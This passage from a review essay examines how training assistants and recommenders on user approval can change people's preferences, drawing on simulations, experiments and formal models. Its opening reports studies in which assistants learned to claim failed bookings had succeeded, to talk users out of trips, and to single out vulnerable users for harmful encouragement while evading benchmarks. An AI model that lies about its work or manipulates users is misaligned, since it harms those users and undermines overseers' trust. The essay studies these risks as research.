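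In the booking conversations, users asked the assistant to book a flight, for example, but the booking software always returned an error that only the assistant could see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the assistant told them about the error. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk users out of the trip by asking, for example, whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

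These habits appeared within a few rounds of training, but every simulated user in the first experiments rewarded the bad behaviour. Real people who ask for help with an addiction would often prefer an honest answer, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of simulated users rewarding harmful encouragement. These users' profiles implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful plans, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. It did the same when their profiles contained no hint of gullibility but differed from other users' profiles in other ways.

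A calculation shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose vulnerable users approve of harmful encouragement 90% of the time and of frank advice 30% of the time, while other users approve of harmful encouragement 10% of the time and of frank advice 80% of the time. If 2% of users are vulnerable, the average approval rate is 11.6% for harmful encouragement and 79% for frank advice.

| What the assistant does | Average approval |
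|---|---|
| Gives everyone frank advice | 79.0% |
| Encourages everyone | 11.6% |
| Encourages only the vulnerable users | 80.2% |

Encouraging everyone would sharply lower the assistant's ratings, but encouraging only the vulnerable users gives the highest average. A company tracking the average would see it rise by 1.2 percentage points and might mistake this for a small improvement in quality.

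Paid raters are harder to target in this way because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate its answer. It can still exploit weaknesses that most raters share, such as having too little time to check a program. An assistant talking with real users can pick up cues from the conversation, and ChatGPT can also use stored facts about the user and summaries of earlier chats.

The main weakness of the study is that the researchers decided how the simulated users would respond to bad advice. They reply that their results matter as long as a small minority of real people sometimes respond this way, and it is plausible that some do. It is less clear whether real ratings would give a model enough to learn from. Han and colleagues had 100,000 examples of Love reactions. If 2% came from vulnerable users, that would be 2,000 examples on many subjects, and only some would reward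 harmful advice. The simulated users, in contrast, rated conversations the researchers built around a few kinds of temptation.

Models from Google's Gemma-2 family learned similar behaviour, including the largest, with 27 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). So the result doesn't depend on one model, but all of these models are small and old compared with those behind current assistants. A more capable model might be better at recognizing vulnerable people, or its safety training might be harder to undo.

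The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so the harmful behaviour did not need long-horizon training. When the researchers tried optimizing over as many as ten steps, training became unstable and the behaviour got no worse. They suspect their method wasn't good enough to exploit the longer horizon.

### Attempts to prevent the harm

Williams and colleagues' attempts to prevent the harm had mixed results. In one, they added standard safety examples to every round of training, which directly tested the sceptic's claim that other data will dilute users' influence. In the therapy conversations, the model kept most of its harmful behaviour even when up to three-quarters of the training data consisted of safety examples. These examples probably taught it to behave well in general without correcting what it had learned about this kind of user. Meta's separate sets of prompts could have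 the same weakness.

The researchers also had a second language model check the training conversations and remove any in which the assistant had behaved harmfully. The second model judged the same answers that users rated, and this approach often worked better. But in the booking conversations, the assistant stopped lying about its bookings and talked people out of their trips instead, which the second model was much less likely to flag as harmful.

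Standard tests mostly missed the problem. On public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language, the models often scored about the same as before training. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores didn't change at all. Adding safety examples improved some scores, but the model still gave vulnerable users harmful encouragement. Williams and colleagues recommend examining conversations like those the model trained on. Usually only the developer can do this, because outsiders don't have the training conversations.

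The researchers also asked some of the trained models to write out their reasoning before answering. The models almost always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good, sometimes by misreading what the user had told them. It is uncertain whether such text reflects how a model reaches its answer, but either way, a developer can't rely on it to reveal a harmful motive.

### Users who say thank you for failed work

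Training on approval can also make an assistant worse when users are just being polite. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested small language models that worked for simulated users during the day and trained each night on the tasks that seemed to have gone well. In one experiment, the model handled customer-service requests about flights and shop orders, and a separate model judged from the customers' final messages which conversations had succeeded.

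It read the customers correctly, but they could see only the conversation, not the company's database, so they often thanked the assistant after it had charged the wrong card or broken a rule. The larger of two models learned from 232 conversations, of which only 47 had really succeeded. That model's success rate on test tasks fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days. This resembles the booking conversations in Williams and colleagues' study, except that nothing suggests the assistant had learned to deceive anyone.

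The fall wasn't entirely due to training on failures that users had thanked the model for. A model trained only on true successes also got worse, from 23% to 13%, perhaps because most of those successes came from one kind of task. With only three runs of each, the difference between 4% and 13% could be due to chance.

In another experiment, the simulated users were shopping online and knew whether they had got what they wanted, but some politely thanked the assistant for trying before giving up. When the judge counted these thanks as approval, three of five runs collapsed after the first night. With a stricter judge that ignored unclear reactions, four of five runs stayed close to the level of runs trained on true outcomes for two weeks. Those four had also lost most of their gains by day 60, even though more than 90% of their training examples were real successes, and Kongsilp doesn't know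 why.

These models are tiny and learned from a few conversations a night instead of millions. The result about customers is more general, because no method of reading a person's reaction can recover information the person didn't have.

### The step that these studies leave out

All of these studies show ratings changing an assistant, but none shows the assistant changing its users' tastes and then learning from the resulting ratings. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, only the model changed from round to round. The advice conversations came closest, because the assistant's answer affected what the user did and how that user rated the next reply. But that influence ended with the conversation, and the next round's new users followed the same rules. Kongsilp's simulated users didn't develop new tastes either.

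Meta's users were real and could have changed, but the live test counted only their reactions. Han and colleagues also don't describe training a later model on reactions to the more affectionate versions. The 28% increase could combine two opposite effects, since some people may have come to expect affection and left a heart more readily each time they received it, while others may have got used to it and stopped reacting.

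Meta could have learned more from the same test, because it had assigned users to the three versions at random. At the end, it could have given everyone the baseline assistant for a few weeks and compared how the three groups reacted. If people who had used the aggressive version gave the baseline's plainer answers fewer hearts than the others did, their standard for a good answer would probably have changed, at least for a while. Meta could also have trained a separate reward model on each group's reactions and checked whether the three models scored the same answers differently. A difference would mean that the assistant's influence on its users had affected the data for training its successor.

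## Whether repeated retraining amplifies early influence or corrects it

Suppose Meta had trained a second assistant on people's reactions to the affectionate one, a third on their reactions to the second, and so on. If the first assistant had made its users a little fonder of affection, that fondness might grow, fade, or stay the same with each round of retraining. None of the studies discussed so far tracks a real product through repeated retraining, so the arguments rest on mathematical models and simulations. Their results differ mostly because of different assumptions about how people change between rounds.

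### Retraining when tastes stay fixed

A feedback loop can do harm even if nobody's taste changes. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users who each valued every item at a fixed amount. In each round, a user picks the item with the highest value of

$$n^{-0.8} \times P,$$

where $n$ is the item's place in the recommender's list and $P$ is what she expects it to be worth to her. She therefore picks the first item over the tenth unless she expects the tenth to be worth more than 6.3 times as much. The recommender then trains on her picks as if they depended only on her taste.

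When the researchers trained each recommender once, similar users' choices briefly overlapped more than they would have with ideal recommendations, then returned to that level. When they retrained after every round, the overlap kept growing, but users didn't get correspondingly more value from the items. This happened with every type of recommender except a random one. Users who got less value from their choices tended to overlap more with others.

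The comparison isn't quite fair to retraining, because the recommenders that trained once had 50 rounds of data from before any personalized recommendations, while the retrained ones had only 10. Some of the difference could be due to this extra initial data.

The effect of repeated retraining also depends on the type of recommender. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) simulated two years of purchases by 2,191 Amazon customers and retrained seven recommenders as the simulated purchases accumulated. When customers bought only what the system recommended, one recommender, which ended up recommending only the 20 most popular products, made their purchases 110% more similar than they would have been without recommendations. The most accurate recommender made purchases up to 33% less similar.

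In Chaney and colleagues' simulation, users' behaviour drifts while their preferences stay fixed. If the recommender disappeared, users would choose as they would have without it, so better data could correct the error. The researchers advise platforms to log what the recommender showed alongside what people chose. In a preliminary test, they reweighted the training data to account for the recommender's influence, which made users' choices less alike and more valuable to them.

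### Interests that grow with exposure

The outlook is worse if recommendations change the tastes themselves. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, write a person's interest in an item as a number $\mu$, positive for liking and negative for dislike. In their simplest model, each showing of the item changes it to

$$\mu_{t+1} = (1+k)\,\mu_t + b.$$

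If $k$ is positive, interest grows without limit in one direction or the other, unless it starts at exactly $-b/k$, where it stays. With $k = 0.1$ and $b = 0$, an interest of 1 becomes 2.6 after ten showings, and a dislike of −1 becomes −2.6. If $k$ is between −2 and 0, interest settles at $-b/k$ wherever it started. With $k = -0.1$ and $b = 0.05$, it settles at 0.5. If $k$ is below −2, interest swings back and forth by ever larger amounts, which is hard to imagine in a person.

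So whether a user's interests become extreme depends on the user, and the recommender affects only how fast. In simulations where interests did become extreme, a recommender that knew them perfectly got there faster than two that had to learn from clicks, and a random one was slowest. Retraining that makes a recommender more accurate would therefore speed up the process. Jiang and colleagues mainly propose always recommending some items at random and regularly adding new ones, so that no item has to appear indefinitely.

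They also prove a result for interests that change partly by chance. Interest will eventually go beyond any limit if it always has some chance of rising further when it is high and of falling further when it is low. Given unlimited time, this happens even to a person whose interest nearly always returns to normal. To prove that interest goes to an extreme and never comes back, they need the stronger assumption that the average change at the extremes is outward.

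Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, add a recommender that learns. It gives each item a score $s$, positive if it expects the user to like the item, and converts the score into a predicted probability of liking, $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. The user's actual probability is

$$\pi = \sigma(s) + \gamma\,a(s)\,r(s), \qquad r(s) = 2.33\,s\,e^{-s^2}.$$

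Here $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is how impressionable the user is, and $a(s)$ is how far the probability can still move, which is $1-\sigma(s)$ for a positive score and $\sigma(s)$ for a negative one. The user always likes a recommended item slightly more than predicted if its score is positive, and slightly less if it is negative.

With a score of 0.5 and a $\gamma$ of 0.5, the system predicts that the user will like the item 62% of the time, but he likes it 79% of the time. If retraining raises the prediction to 79%, his actual rate rises to 85%, so the prediction is too low again. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that if the items are varied enough to cover every dimension of taste in the model, retraining stops changing the scores only when they are all zero. From any other start, the numbers that represent the user's tastes grow in overall size with every round, and in simulations the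 predicted probabilities moved toward 0 or 1.

This result depends heavily on the formula for $\pi$, which contains nothing about the user except $\gamma$ and so gives users no tastes of their own that could prove the system wrong. If a faulty first model gave a man who hates horror films a 62% chance of liking one, the formula would make his real chance 79%.

The researchers also ran an experiment on Facebook with users for whom more than a quarter of the videos they saw in a week were probably borderline nudity. For half of these users, they cut the scores of such videos by 90%. Over three weeks, that half saw fewer of the videos, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. Kalimeris and colleagues see this as evidence that the loop had harmed users' experience. But the recommender may simply have overestimated how much of this content people wanted, and the experiment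 didn't measure whether their tastes had changed.

In Dean and Morgenstern's *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022), a person's taste $p$ and each item $q$ are directions, as in Carroll and colleagues' simulation. People move toward items they like and away from items they dislike:

$$p_{t+1} \propto p_t + \eta\,(p_t^{\top} q_t)\,q_t,$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed and the result is rescaled to length one. If the system keeps recommending the same item, taste converges on that item if the person liked it at all to begin with, and on its opposite if they disliked it. Suppose a taste starts at 60° from an item, which gives a rating of 0.5 out of a possible 1. With $\eta = 0.1$, the angle falls to 34° after ten recommendations and the rating rises to 0.83.

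High ratings are therefore easy to get, because the system only needs to find something the person slightly likes and keep recommending it. Two systems that start with different items could give the same person different tastes and both end up with perfect ratings from her. Neither system's ratings would then indicate anything to correct.

Dean and Morgenstern also show how to avoid this if the system knows the person's initial taste and has varied enough items to recommend. In two dimensions, it could alternate between items 30° to either side of her taste, so that the sideways pulls roughly cancel. They also give conditions under which a system can infer her initial taste from her reactions, even though each recommendation changes her taste.

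### When retraining settles down

Performative prediction, named after Perdomo and colleagues' *Performative Prediction* (2020), is a more general theory of when, if ever, retraining settles down. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that people produce while it is in use, so retraining leaves it unchanged.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

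$$\varepsilon < \frac{c}{L}.$$

The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ is the most the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. The loss, the measure of error that training minimizes, must curve upward around its minimum with a strength of at least $c$, and its slope must change by at most $L$ for each unit of change in the model or the data. When the condition holds, each round of retraining shrinks the distance to the stable model by at least a fixed proportion. For a model that predicts one number and minimizes squared error, $c$ and $L$ are equal, so the data must shift by less than the model does.

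*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any of these assumptions fails. For instance, an app that sends every driver down whichever of two roads was emptier yesterday would jam the roads on alternate days. Perdomo and colleagues give a toy example in which the retrained model likewise switches between predicting 1 and 0 forever, although always predicting one half would do best. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that retraining converges in more cases when it uses data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one.

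Kalimeris and colleagues point out that many real recommenders, including the type they study, don't meet the theorem's requirements. A recommender can also be stable without serving its users well. For example, a feed would be stable if it had turned all its users into keen followers of political commentary and correctly predicted that they would click on it.

### Hardt's stable signal

The theorem covers only systems with a weak influence on their data. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, argues that retraining can work even when the influence is strong. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that the average response to an item is

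$$\alpha f^* + \beta f_t,$$

where $f_t$ is the prediction of the model in use and $f^*$ is the stable signal, a part of the response that doesn't depend on any model. In his example, the response is the time people spend watching a video and the stable signal is the video's quality. The prediction matters because the platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently.

Retraining minimizes squared error plus a penalty, $\delta f^2$, on large predictions. The best prediction is then the average response divided by $1+\delta$:

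$$f_{t+1} = \frac{\alpha f^* + \beta f_t}{1+\delta}.$$

This rule has its fixed point at $\alpha f^*/(1+\delta-\beta)$, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance from it by $\beta/(1+\delta)$, so retraining converges from any starting point if $|\beta| < 1+\delta$. Developers usually add a penalty like the one weighted by $\delta$ to stop a model from fitting noise, but here it keeps the model's own influence from building up.

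Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.2 and $\beta$ is 1.2, so the model's influence is six times as strong as the signal. Video A has quality 1 and video B has quality 0.5, but the first model predicts 0 for A and 2 for B.

| Round | A, no penalty | B, no penalty | A, $\delta = 0.5$ | B, $\delta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 2.50 | 0.13 | 1.67 |
| 5 | 1.49 | 5.72 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
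| 10 | 5.19 | 14.98 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 20 | 37.34 | 95.34 | 0.66 | 0.35 |

Without the penalty, both predictions grow without limit and the worse video stays ahead. With a $\delta$ of 0.5, each round multiplies the initial error by 0.8 ($1.2/1.5$), and A overtakes B in round nine. The predictions settle at 0.67 and 0.33, which are in the same proportion as the true qualities but not equal to them. Hardt stresses that retraining recovers the ranking, not the absolute numbers.

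A platform that needs only the ranking can instead rescale all its predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. Hardt proves that this recovers the ranking for any positive $\beta$ from almost any starting point, though it converges more slowly when the signal is weak.

The ranking is reliable only if the model influences responses to every item equally. Suppose prominent display has little effect on watch time for a lecture ($\beta = 0.2$) but a strong effect for a prank clip ($\beta = 1.2$). If the lecture's quality is 1 and the clip's is 0.8, the same penalty leads to predictions of 0.15 for the lecture and 0.53 for the clip. Retraining still converges, as Hardt proves for unequal influence, but the model ranks the clip first because display affects its watch time more.

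Hardt applies the same idea to language models that train partly on text from earlier models. Text from a fixed, high-quality source is the stable signal. If each new training set is 10% such text and 90% output from the latest model, the initial error shrinks by a tenth every round. If the developer instead keeps all the old text and adds new text in the same proportions, the error still disappears eventually, but halving it takes about 1,000 times as many rounds as have already passed. This calculation assumes the source stays the same, which would no longer be true if people began to write like the models they use.

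### When taste itself moves

In Hardt's watch-time example, a bad early model changes which videos people see but not how good the videos are. If the early model has changed what people like, their later responses may no longer contain the original signal. Hardt shows that the starting model's influence still fades when the signal changes over time, but only if the signal changes for reasons unrelated to that model.

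The following illustration comes from none of these papers. Let a man's taste for cooking videos start at 0 and the model's estimate of it at 1. Each round, the new model copies his taste from the round before, while his taste moves 10% of the way toward the current model:

$$m_{t+1} = p_t, \qquad p_{t+1} = p_t + 0.1\,(m_t - p_t).$$

His taste rises to 0.1, then falls to about 0.09 and stays there, and the model's estimate settles at the same value. This happens because $p + 0.1m$ never changes. It equals 0.1 at the start, so when his taste $p$ and the model's estimate $m$ are equal, both must be $0.1/1.1$, or about 0.09. The first model's mistake has permanently changed his taste, although every later model measured it correctly.

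If his taste also moves 5% of the way back to its original value each round, the mark halves about every 15 rounds. The table compares these two cases with a third, in which the platform never retrains, its estimate stays at 1, and his taste does not move back toward its original value.

| Round | Taste with no retraining | Taste with retraining | Taste with retraining and a 5% pull back |
|---|---|---|---|
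| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 15 | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 30 | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 60 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Retraining helps a lot here even without the pull, because it stops the model from moving his taste all the way to 1. It works best when it starts early. If the platform waited ten rounds before copying his taste, it would copy a taste of 0.65, and his taste would stay there.

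Any pull back to the original taste, however weak, eventually erases the effect of early influence, but how long this takes can matter more than whether it happens. With a pull of 1% instead of 5%, the effect takes about 76 rounds of retraining to halve, which is more than six years for a platform that retrains monthly.

Hardt's penalty can't replace the pull, because it limits the size of predictions and contains no information about what the man used to like. It would return his taste to its starting point only because that point is 0. If his original taste were 0.5, the penalty would keep the model's estimate below his taste, and his taste would follow the estimate down toward 0.

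The dispute over amplification is therefore about whether people keep some part of their taste that the system doesn't influence. Hardt assumes they do. The models of Kalimeris and colleagues and of Dean and Morgenstern include no such part, and in Jiang and colleagues' model, whether people keep one depends on the sign of $k$.

### Data that could settle it

The experiments on real users don't settle this. Switching off X's algorithm for seven weeks did not move users' opinions back, which might suggest that nothing pulls people back toward their earlier views, but these users still followed accounts that the algorithm may have led them to. The sleep campaign's effect on total app use faded after about six weeks, which might suggest that something does pull people back toward their earlier habits, but the recommender was running throughout and could have caused the fading.

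Hardt offers a way to estimate the stable signal without an experiment. If his equation holds, each change in the model is $\beta/(1+\delta)$ times the previous change, so three successive models are enough to calculate $\beta$ and then the signal. For video A with the penalty, the first three predictions are 0, 0.133 and 0.24. The second change is 0.8 times the first, and multiplying 0.8 by $1+\delta$, which is 1.5, gives the correct $\beta$ of 1.2.

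This method can give badly wrong estimates when taste changes. In the cooking example without the pull, the successive models are 1, 0, 0.1, 0.09 and 0.091. These fit Hardt's equation exactly, with a $\beta$ of −0.1 and a stable signal of 0.1. But the man's original taste was 0, and the apparent signal comes from the first model's effect on him. If the first model had started at 2, the method would have found a signal of 0.2. Hardt warns that successive models no longer reveal $\beta$ when the signal changes over time, but a developer could not detect the problem from this sequence.

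To test whether retraining amplifies or corrects early influence, a platform could, for example, raise its initial estimate of interest in cooking for a random half of its new users, then retrain for everyone as usual. Every few months, it would compare what the two halves chose when given the same videos and the same information. If the gap between the halves levelled off above zero, early influence would be permanent, at least over that period. If the gap kept shrinking, the rate would show how strong the correction is. The platform would also need to reset the accounts people follow.

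In the illustration, the gap after 15 rounds would be 0.09 without a pull and 0.05 with a 5% pull. If people's tastes vary with a standard deviation of 1, telling these apart would take roughly 8,000 people in each half. A large platform could easily include that many, but the test would take more than a year of monthly retraining, and hardly anyone outside the company could run it.

Randomly changing an item's position for a day is much quicker and would show how strongly display affects clicks. But it measures only immediate influence, which can be large even when tastes are fixed and small even when they are drifting.

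The test is harder with an assistant, because one model usually learns from everybody's ratings. A developer would have to train two versions separately for many rounds, one that started warm and one that started blunt, each only on its own users' ratings. It could then offer both groups of users the same choice between frank and encouraging answers. Adding paid raters' judgments to the training would make each version more stable, since the raters don't use the product and their standards needn't change with it. But that would tie the assistant to the raters' tastes, and the users' own tastes might still have changed.

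## Which preference changes to penalize in an assistant

The size of a preference change can't be the test for whether to penalize it. Suppose a student starts the year hating algebra and ends it solving problems for fun, because she had a good tutor. Over the same year, a man who used to value frank advice comes to want only praise, because his assistant flattered him. The student may have changed more than the man, but hardly anyone would want to penalize her tutor.

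AI systems can also cause large changes that many people would welcome. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites an experiment by Costello and colleagues in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. This was a change in belief, but a system that infers preferences from people's responses could easily mistake it for a change in preference.

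Carroll and colleagues left designers to list the preference changes they would trust. A developer who could predict exactly how every reply would change a user would still have to write that list. The user's opinion may not settle what belongs on it, because the user may judge a change differently before and after it happens.

### Whose preferences should count

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues study this problem with what they call a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function. The dynamic-reward version adds a person whose evaluations can change:

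$$\langle \mathcal S, \Theta, \mathcal A, \mathcal T, R_\theta \rangle.$$

$\mathcal S$ is the set of states of the outside world, and $\mathcal A$ is the set of actions the system can take. $\Theta$ is the set of the person's possible cognitive states $\theta$, which include preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates an action. $\mathcal T$ gives the probability of each next state of both the world and the person. $R_\theta$ is the score the person would give an action while in state $\theta$.

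The same person can therefore give the same action different scores at different times. If no policy is best by the scores from every cognitive state the person could reach, the problem is "normatively ambiguous", and the designer has to choose which state's scores to use.

In one of their examples, a system can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially scores the theories at −100 and being left alone at 10. Seeing the theories makes him a believer, and he then scores them at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the system then leaves him alone, he returns to his original views. The table gives the totals over five steps under four of the eight objectives the researchers compare.

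| Objective | Preferences that score each step | Always show the theories | Never show them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob's at that step | 300 | 50 |
| Final reward | Bob's at the end | 500 | 50 |
| Initial reward | Bob's at the start | −500 | 50 |
| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have had if left alone | −500 | 50 |

Real-time reward, the objective closest to long-horizon training on clicks, favours converting Bob whenever there are at least three steps. Final reward favours converting him even if there is only one step. Carroll, Foote and colleagues think standard training on human ratings resembles final reward, because an answer may already have persuaded people by the time they rate it.

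The other four objectives don't convert Bob, unless the designer picks the wrong preferences to serve:

- Myopic reward counts only the next response, so it leaves Bob alone at first. If he were already a believer, it would keep showing him the theories.
- Privileged reward uses whichever preferences the designer considers correct.
- Constrained real-time reward allows only policies under which Bob's preferences develop as they would have without the system.
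- ParetoUD, short for Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability, allows only policies that every reachable version of Bob considers at least as good as doing nothing. Among these, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another.

Most people would probably side with the original Bob and reject the first two objectives in the table. But the researchers also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI trainer can urge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she rates being urged −100 and being left alone 10. Exercise gives her energy, and she then rates being urged 100 and being left alone −100.

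Diana's numbers are the same as Bob's, so a formula that uses only these numbers must give the same result for both. Either the feed converts Bob and the trainer gets Diana off the couch, or they leave both people alone. Someone who wants the trainer to urge Diana but the feed to leave Bob alone needs a reason beyond the scores, such as the fact that the conspiracy theories are false.

A critic could reply that a more complete model would include this fact. Carroll, Foote and colleagues accept that such a model is possible in principle, but they doubt that designers could include every relevant fact for a system as open-ended as a general assistant, which might influence someone's hobbies, politics and friendships in a single week.

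A defender of real-time reward could also argue that Bob really is better off as a believer if the scores are right, but only by assuming that 100 points mean the same to both versions of him. In another hypothetical case, a person would rather not be influenced, both before and after the change, but real-time reward still favours the influence because the changed person gives everything higher scores.

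### Too much influence or too much caution

Using someone's original preferences can keep those preferences from changing, though it looks safer. If Bob were a believer when the system first learned his preferences, optimizing initial reward would keep him one, even if he later began to change his mind. Carroll, Foote and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking him again would not necessarily help, because by then he might sincerely give the same answer.

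Initial reward can also lead a system to change someone. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. If his assistant persuades him to become one, he will hate it. Initial reward is still higher if the assistant persuades him and keeps him writing, because the original Derek wanted to be a poet. The same is true of natural shifts reward, since he would have kept his ambition without the assistant.

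Myopic reward can favour clickbait, which gets a good response now but loses the user's trust later. It is also hard to tell whether a system is really myopic. Suppose a developer trains a model to predict how long users will stay after each reply, always gives the reply with the highest prediction, and retrains on the results. Carroll, Foote and colleagues show that if the predictions are accurate enough and conditions don't change, this procedure converges on the best long-horizon policy, even though the system chooses only one reply at a time.

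Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD have the opposite weakness, since in both Bob's and Diana's cases they rule out everything except doing nothing. ParetoUD is more useful when all versions of a person agree on something. Taylor, for example, can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is better, but both prefer either career to remaining stuck, so ParetoUD lets an assistant encourage either one.

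In a general-purpose assistant, ParetoUD might be too permissive instead. Suppose an assistant fixes a woman's spreadsheets every day and also flatters her. The version of her who likes flattery would certainly prefer this assistant to none, and the version who dislikes it might too. If both do, ParetoUD can't be used to choose between this assistant and an equally skilled frank one, because both versions would prefer either assistant to none but disagree about which is best.

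The researchers conclude that all eight objectives either risk questionable influence or are too cautious to be practical. They suspect that no single objective is right in every setting. They are still cautiously optimistic that AI systems could make acceptable trade-offs, because people manage to help friends whose goals change without a theory of how to do it.

### Asking people how they want to change

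The missing information might be people's meta-preferences, or what they want to want. Ashton and Franklin would use these to distinguish Bob from Diana. Diana may wish that she liked exercise, while Bob probably has no wish to believe in conspiracies. Someone can also enjoy a film and wish they didn't, which Ashton and Franklin call a guilty pleasure. They argue that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary ones, since walking past a fast-food restaurant may change what a person wants for lunch but not their wish to be healthy.

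People also have preferences about how they change. A man might want to come to like running by practising, but object if an app manipulated him into liking it, even if the app told him what it was doing. So a developer would need to ask about methods as well as results.

This approach is easier to use with an assistant, which can ask people how they want their preferences to change. But an assistant also talks with people about what they should want, which makes the approach easier to undermine. The woman with the bakery plan might say in January that she enjoys encouragement but wishes she could take criticism better. After a year of warm replies, she might decide that this wish was just a lack of self-confidence. Her meta-preference would then support the change the assistant had caused.

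Appealing to a still higher preference only moves the problem up a level. Carroll, Foote and colleagues report that the economist David George replied that most changes affect only ordinary preferences, so people can still judge those changes by their meta-preferences unless both change together. An assistant that discusses both kinds of preference may well change them together.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew suggests the stricter condition that people should approve, both before and after, of interventions that steer their choices. This would exclude the flatterer if the man had said at the start that he didn't want to depend on praise. But it could also exclude the good tutor, because the student might have said in September that she had no wish to enjoy algebra.

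### Limiting how preferences form

Kanwal and Tran propose limits on the process that forms preferences. Their approach, constructive alignment, lets a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within five limits. The system must not create too much conflict between the person's short-term wants and deeper commitments, leave the person with too much regret, shift their preferences too far or too fast, or increase the factual errors on which their preferences depend. It should also keep their options open when its estimate of what they want is uncertain.

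The limit on influence is the closest to Carroll and colleagues' penalty. If $\pi$ is the assistant's policy and $\pi_0$ is a baseline policy, the shift at time $t$ is

$$\Delta(t) = d\left(\mathbb E_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb E_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\right),$$

where $\theta_t$ here stands for preferences only and $d$ is a measure of distance. No single shift may exceed a maximum $\delta_{\max}$, and the shifts may not add up to more than a budget $B$. For a tutoring app, the baseline could be a human tutor. The app could then make a student like algebra as much as a human tutor would, without using any of its budget.

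This handles the tutor example better than a limit on size alone. The limit on factual errors also rules out some flattery, such as telling the woman that her bakery is sure to succeed. But an assistant can praise her courage without saying anything false and still make her want more praise.

The limit on regret may not prevent this either, because it depends on her final preferences. If she has come to love encouragement, she won't regret the change, just as Bob the believer doesn't regret his conversion. A budget limits how much an assistant may change her, but training on approval would still reward it for making whichever changes within that budget raise approval most.

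Kanwal and Tran don't specify the baseline, the distance measure or the size of each limit, and they acknowledge that these choices involve value judgments. They also acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when a person's existing path includes addiction or violence, because leaving that person alone isn't neutral.

### The cost of holding people still

Any limit on change could also keep people from changing when they should. Tomašev and colleagues examine this risk with a mathematical model of a society in which everyone has a personal assistant. A user's values $V$ move toward the assistant's record of those values, $M$, and toward the values that best suit current conditions, $E$. The record, in turn, follows the user:

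$$\dot V = \alpha(M-V) + w(E-V), \qquad \dot M = \lambda(V-M).$$

A dot means the rate of change, $\alpha$ is the strength of the assistant's influence, $w$ is how quickly the user learns from the world, and $\lambda$ is how quickly the assistant updates its record. If conditions change at a steady speed $v$, the user's values end up trailing behind them by

$$\frac{\alpha+\lambda}{\lambda w}\,v.$$

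With $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ at 0.1, $w$ at 0.05 and $v$ at 0.002, the user's values trail conditions by 0.08. Without the assistant, they would trail by 0.04. If the assistant never updated its record, the same equations imply that the user's values would eventually change a third as fast as conditions, and the gap would grow without limit.

In the simulations, when conditions changed suddenly and by a large amount, users whose assistants strongly influenced them got stuck far from the values that now suited them. They kept using the assistants because people in this model stop only when an assistant disagrees with them, and these assistants were out of date in the same way as their users.

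The model assumes that one set of values suits each group best and that people learn toward it, so it doesn't show that faster change is better in general. The assistant can pull users only toward values they recently held, never toward values that would earn it more approval, so the model has no equivalent of the man who learns to want praise. Tomašev and colleagues say that they make no prescriptive ethical claims and that resisting social change can be a moral duty.

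Still, the model shows a weakness in penalizing any departure from a user's initial preferences, which also change for reasons unrelated to the assistant. A person who has used an assistant for ten years will have aged, and may have changed jobs or had children. A better baseline would be how similar people's preferences changed over the same ten years.

### What the penalty would need

Carroll and colleagues infer people's preferences from which item they pick from a list. An assistant usually gives one reply, and the user may answer with a question, press thumbs-up or close the window. None of these shows what the user would have chosen instead. A developer could get closer to the recommender setting by sometimes offering two replies, as ChatGPT has done, and scoring each on traits such as frankness, warmth and length. A choice model could then estimate how much each trait matters to the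 user.

The two replies would need to contain the same facts. If only the frank one mentions that rent would use up most of the woman's savings, she may choose it for that information rather than its tone. The model would also have to track her beliefs separately from her preferences, as Kanwal and Tran do in their equations. Kanwal and Tran also separate the assistant's replies from the design of the app around them, since a prominent thumbs-up button or a daily reminder could influence her too.

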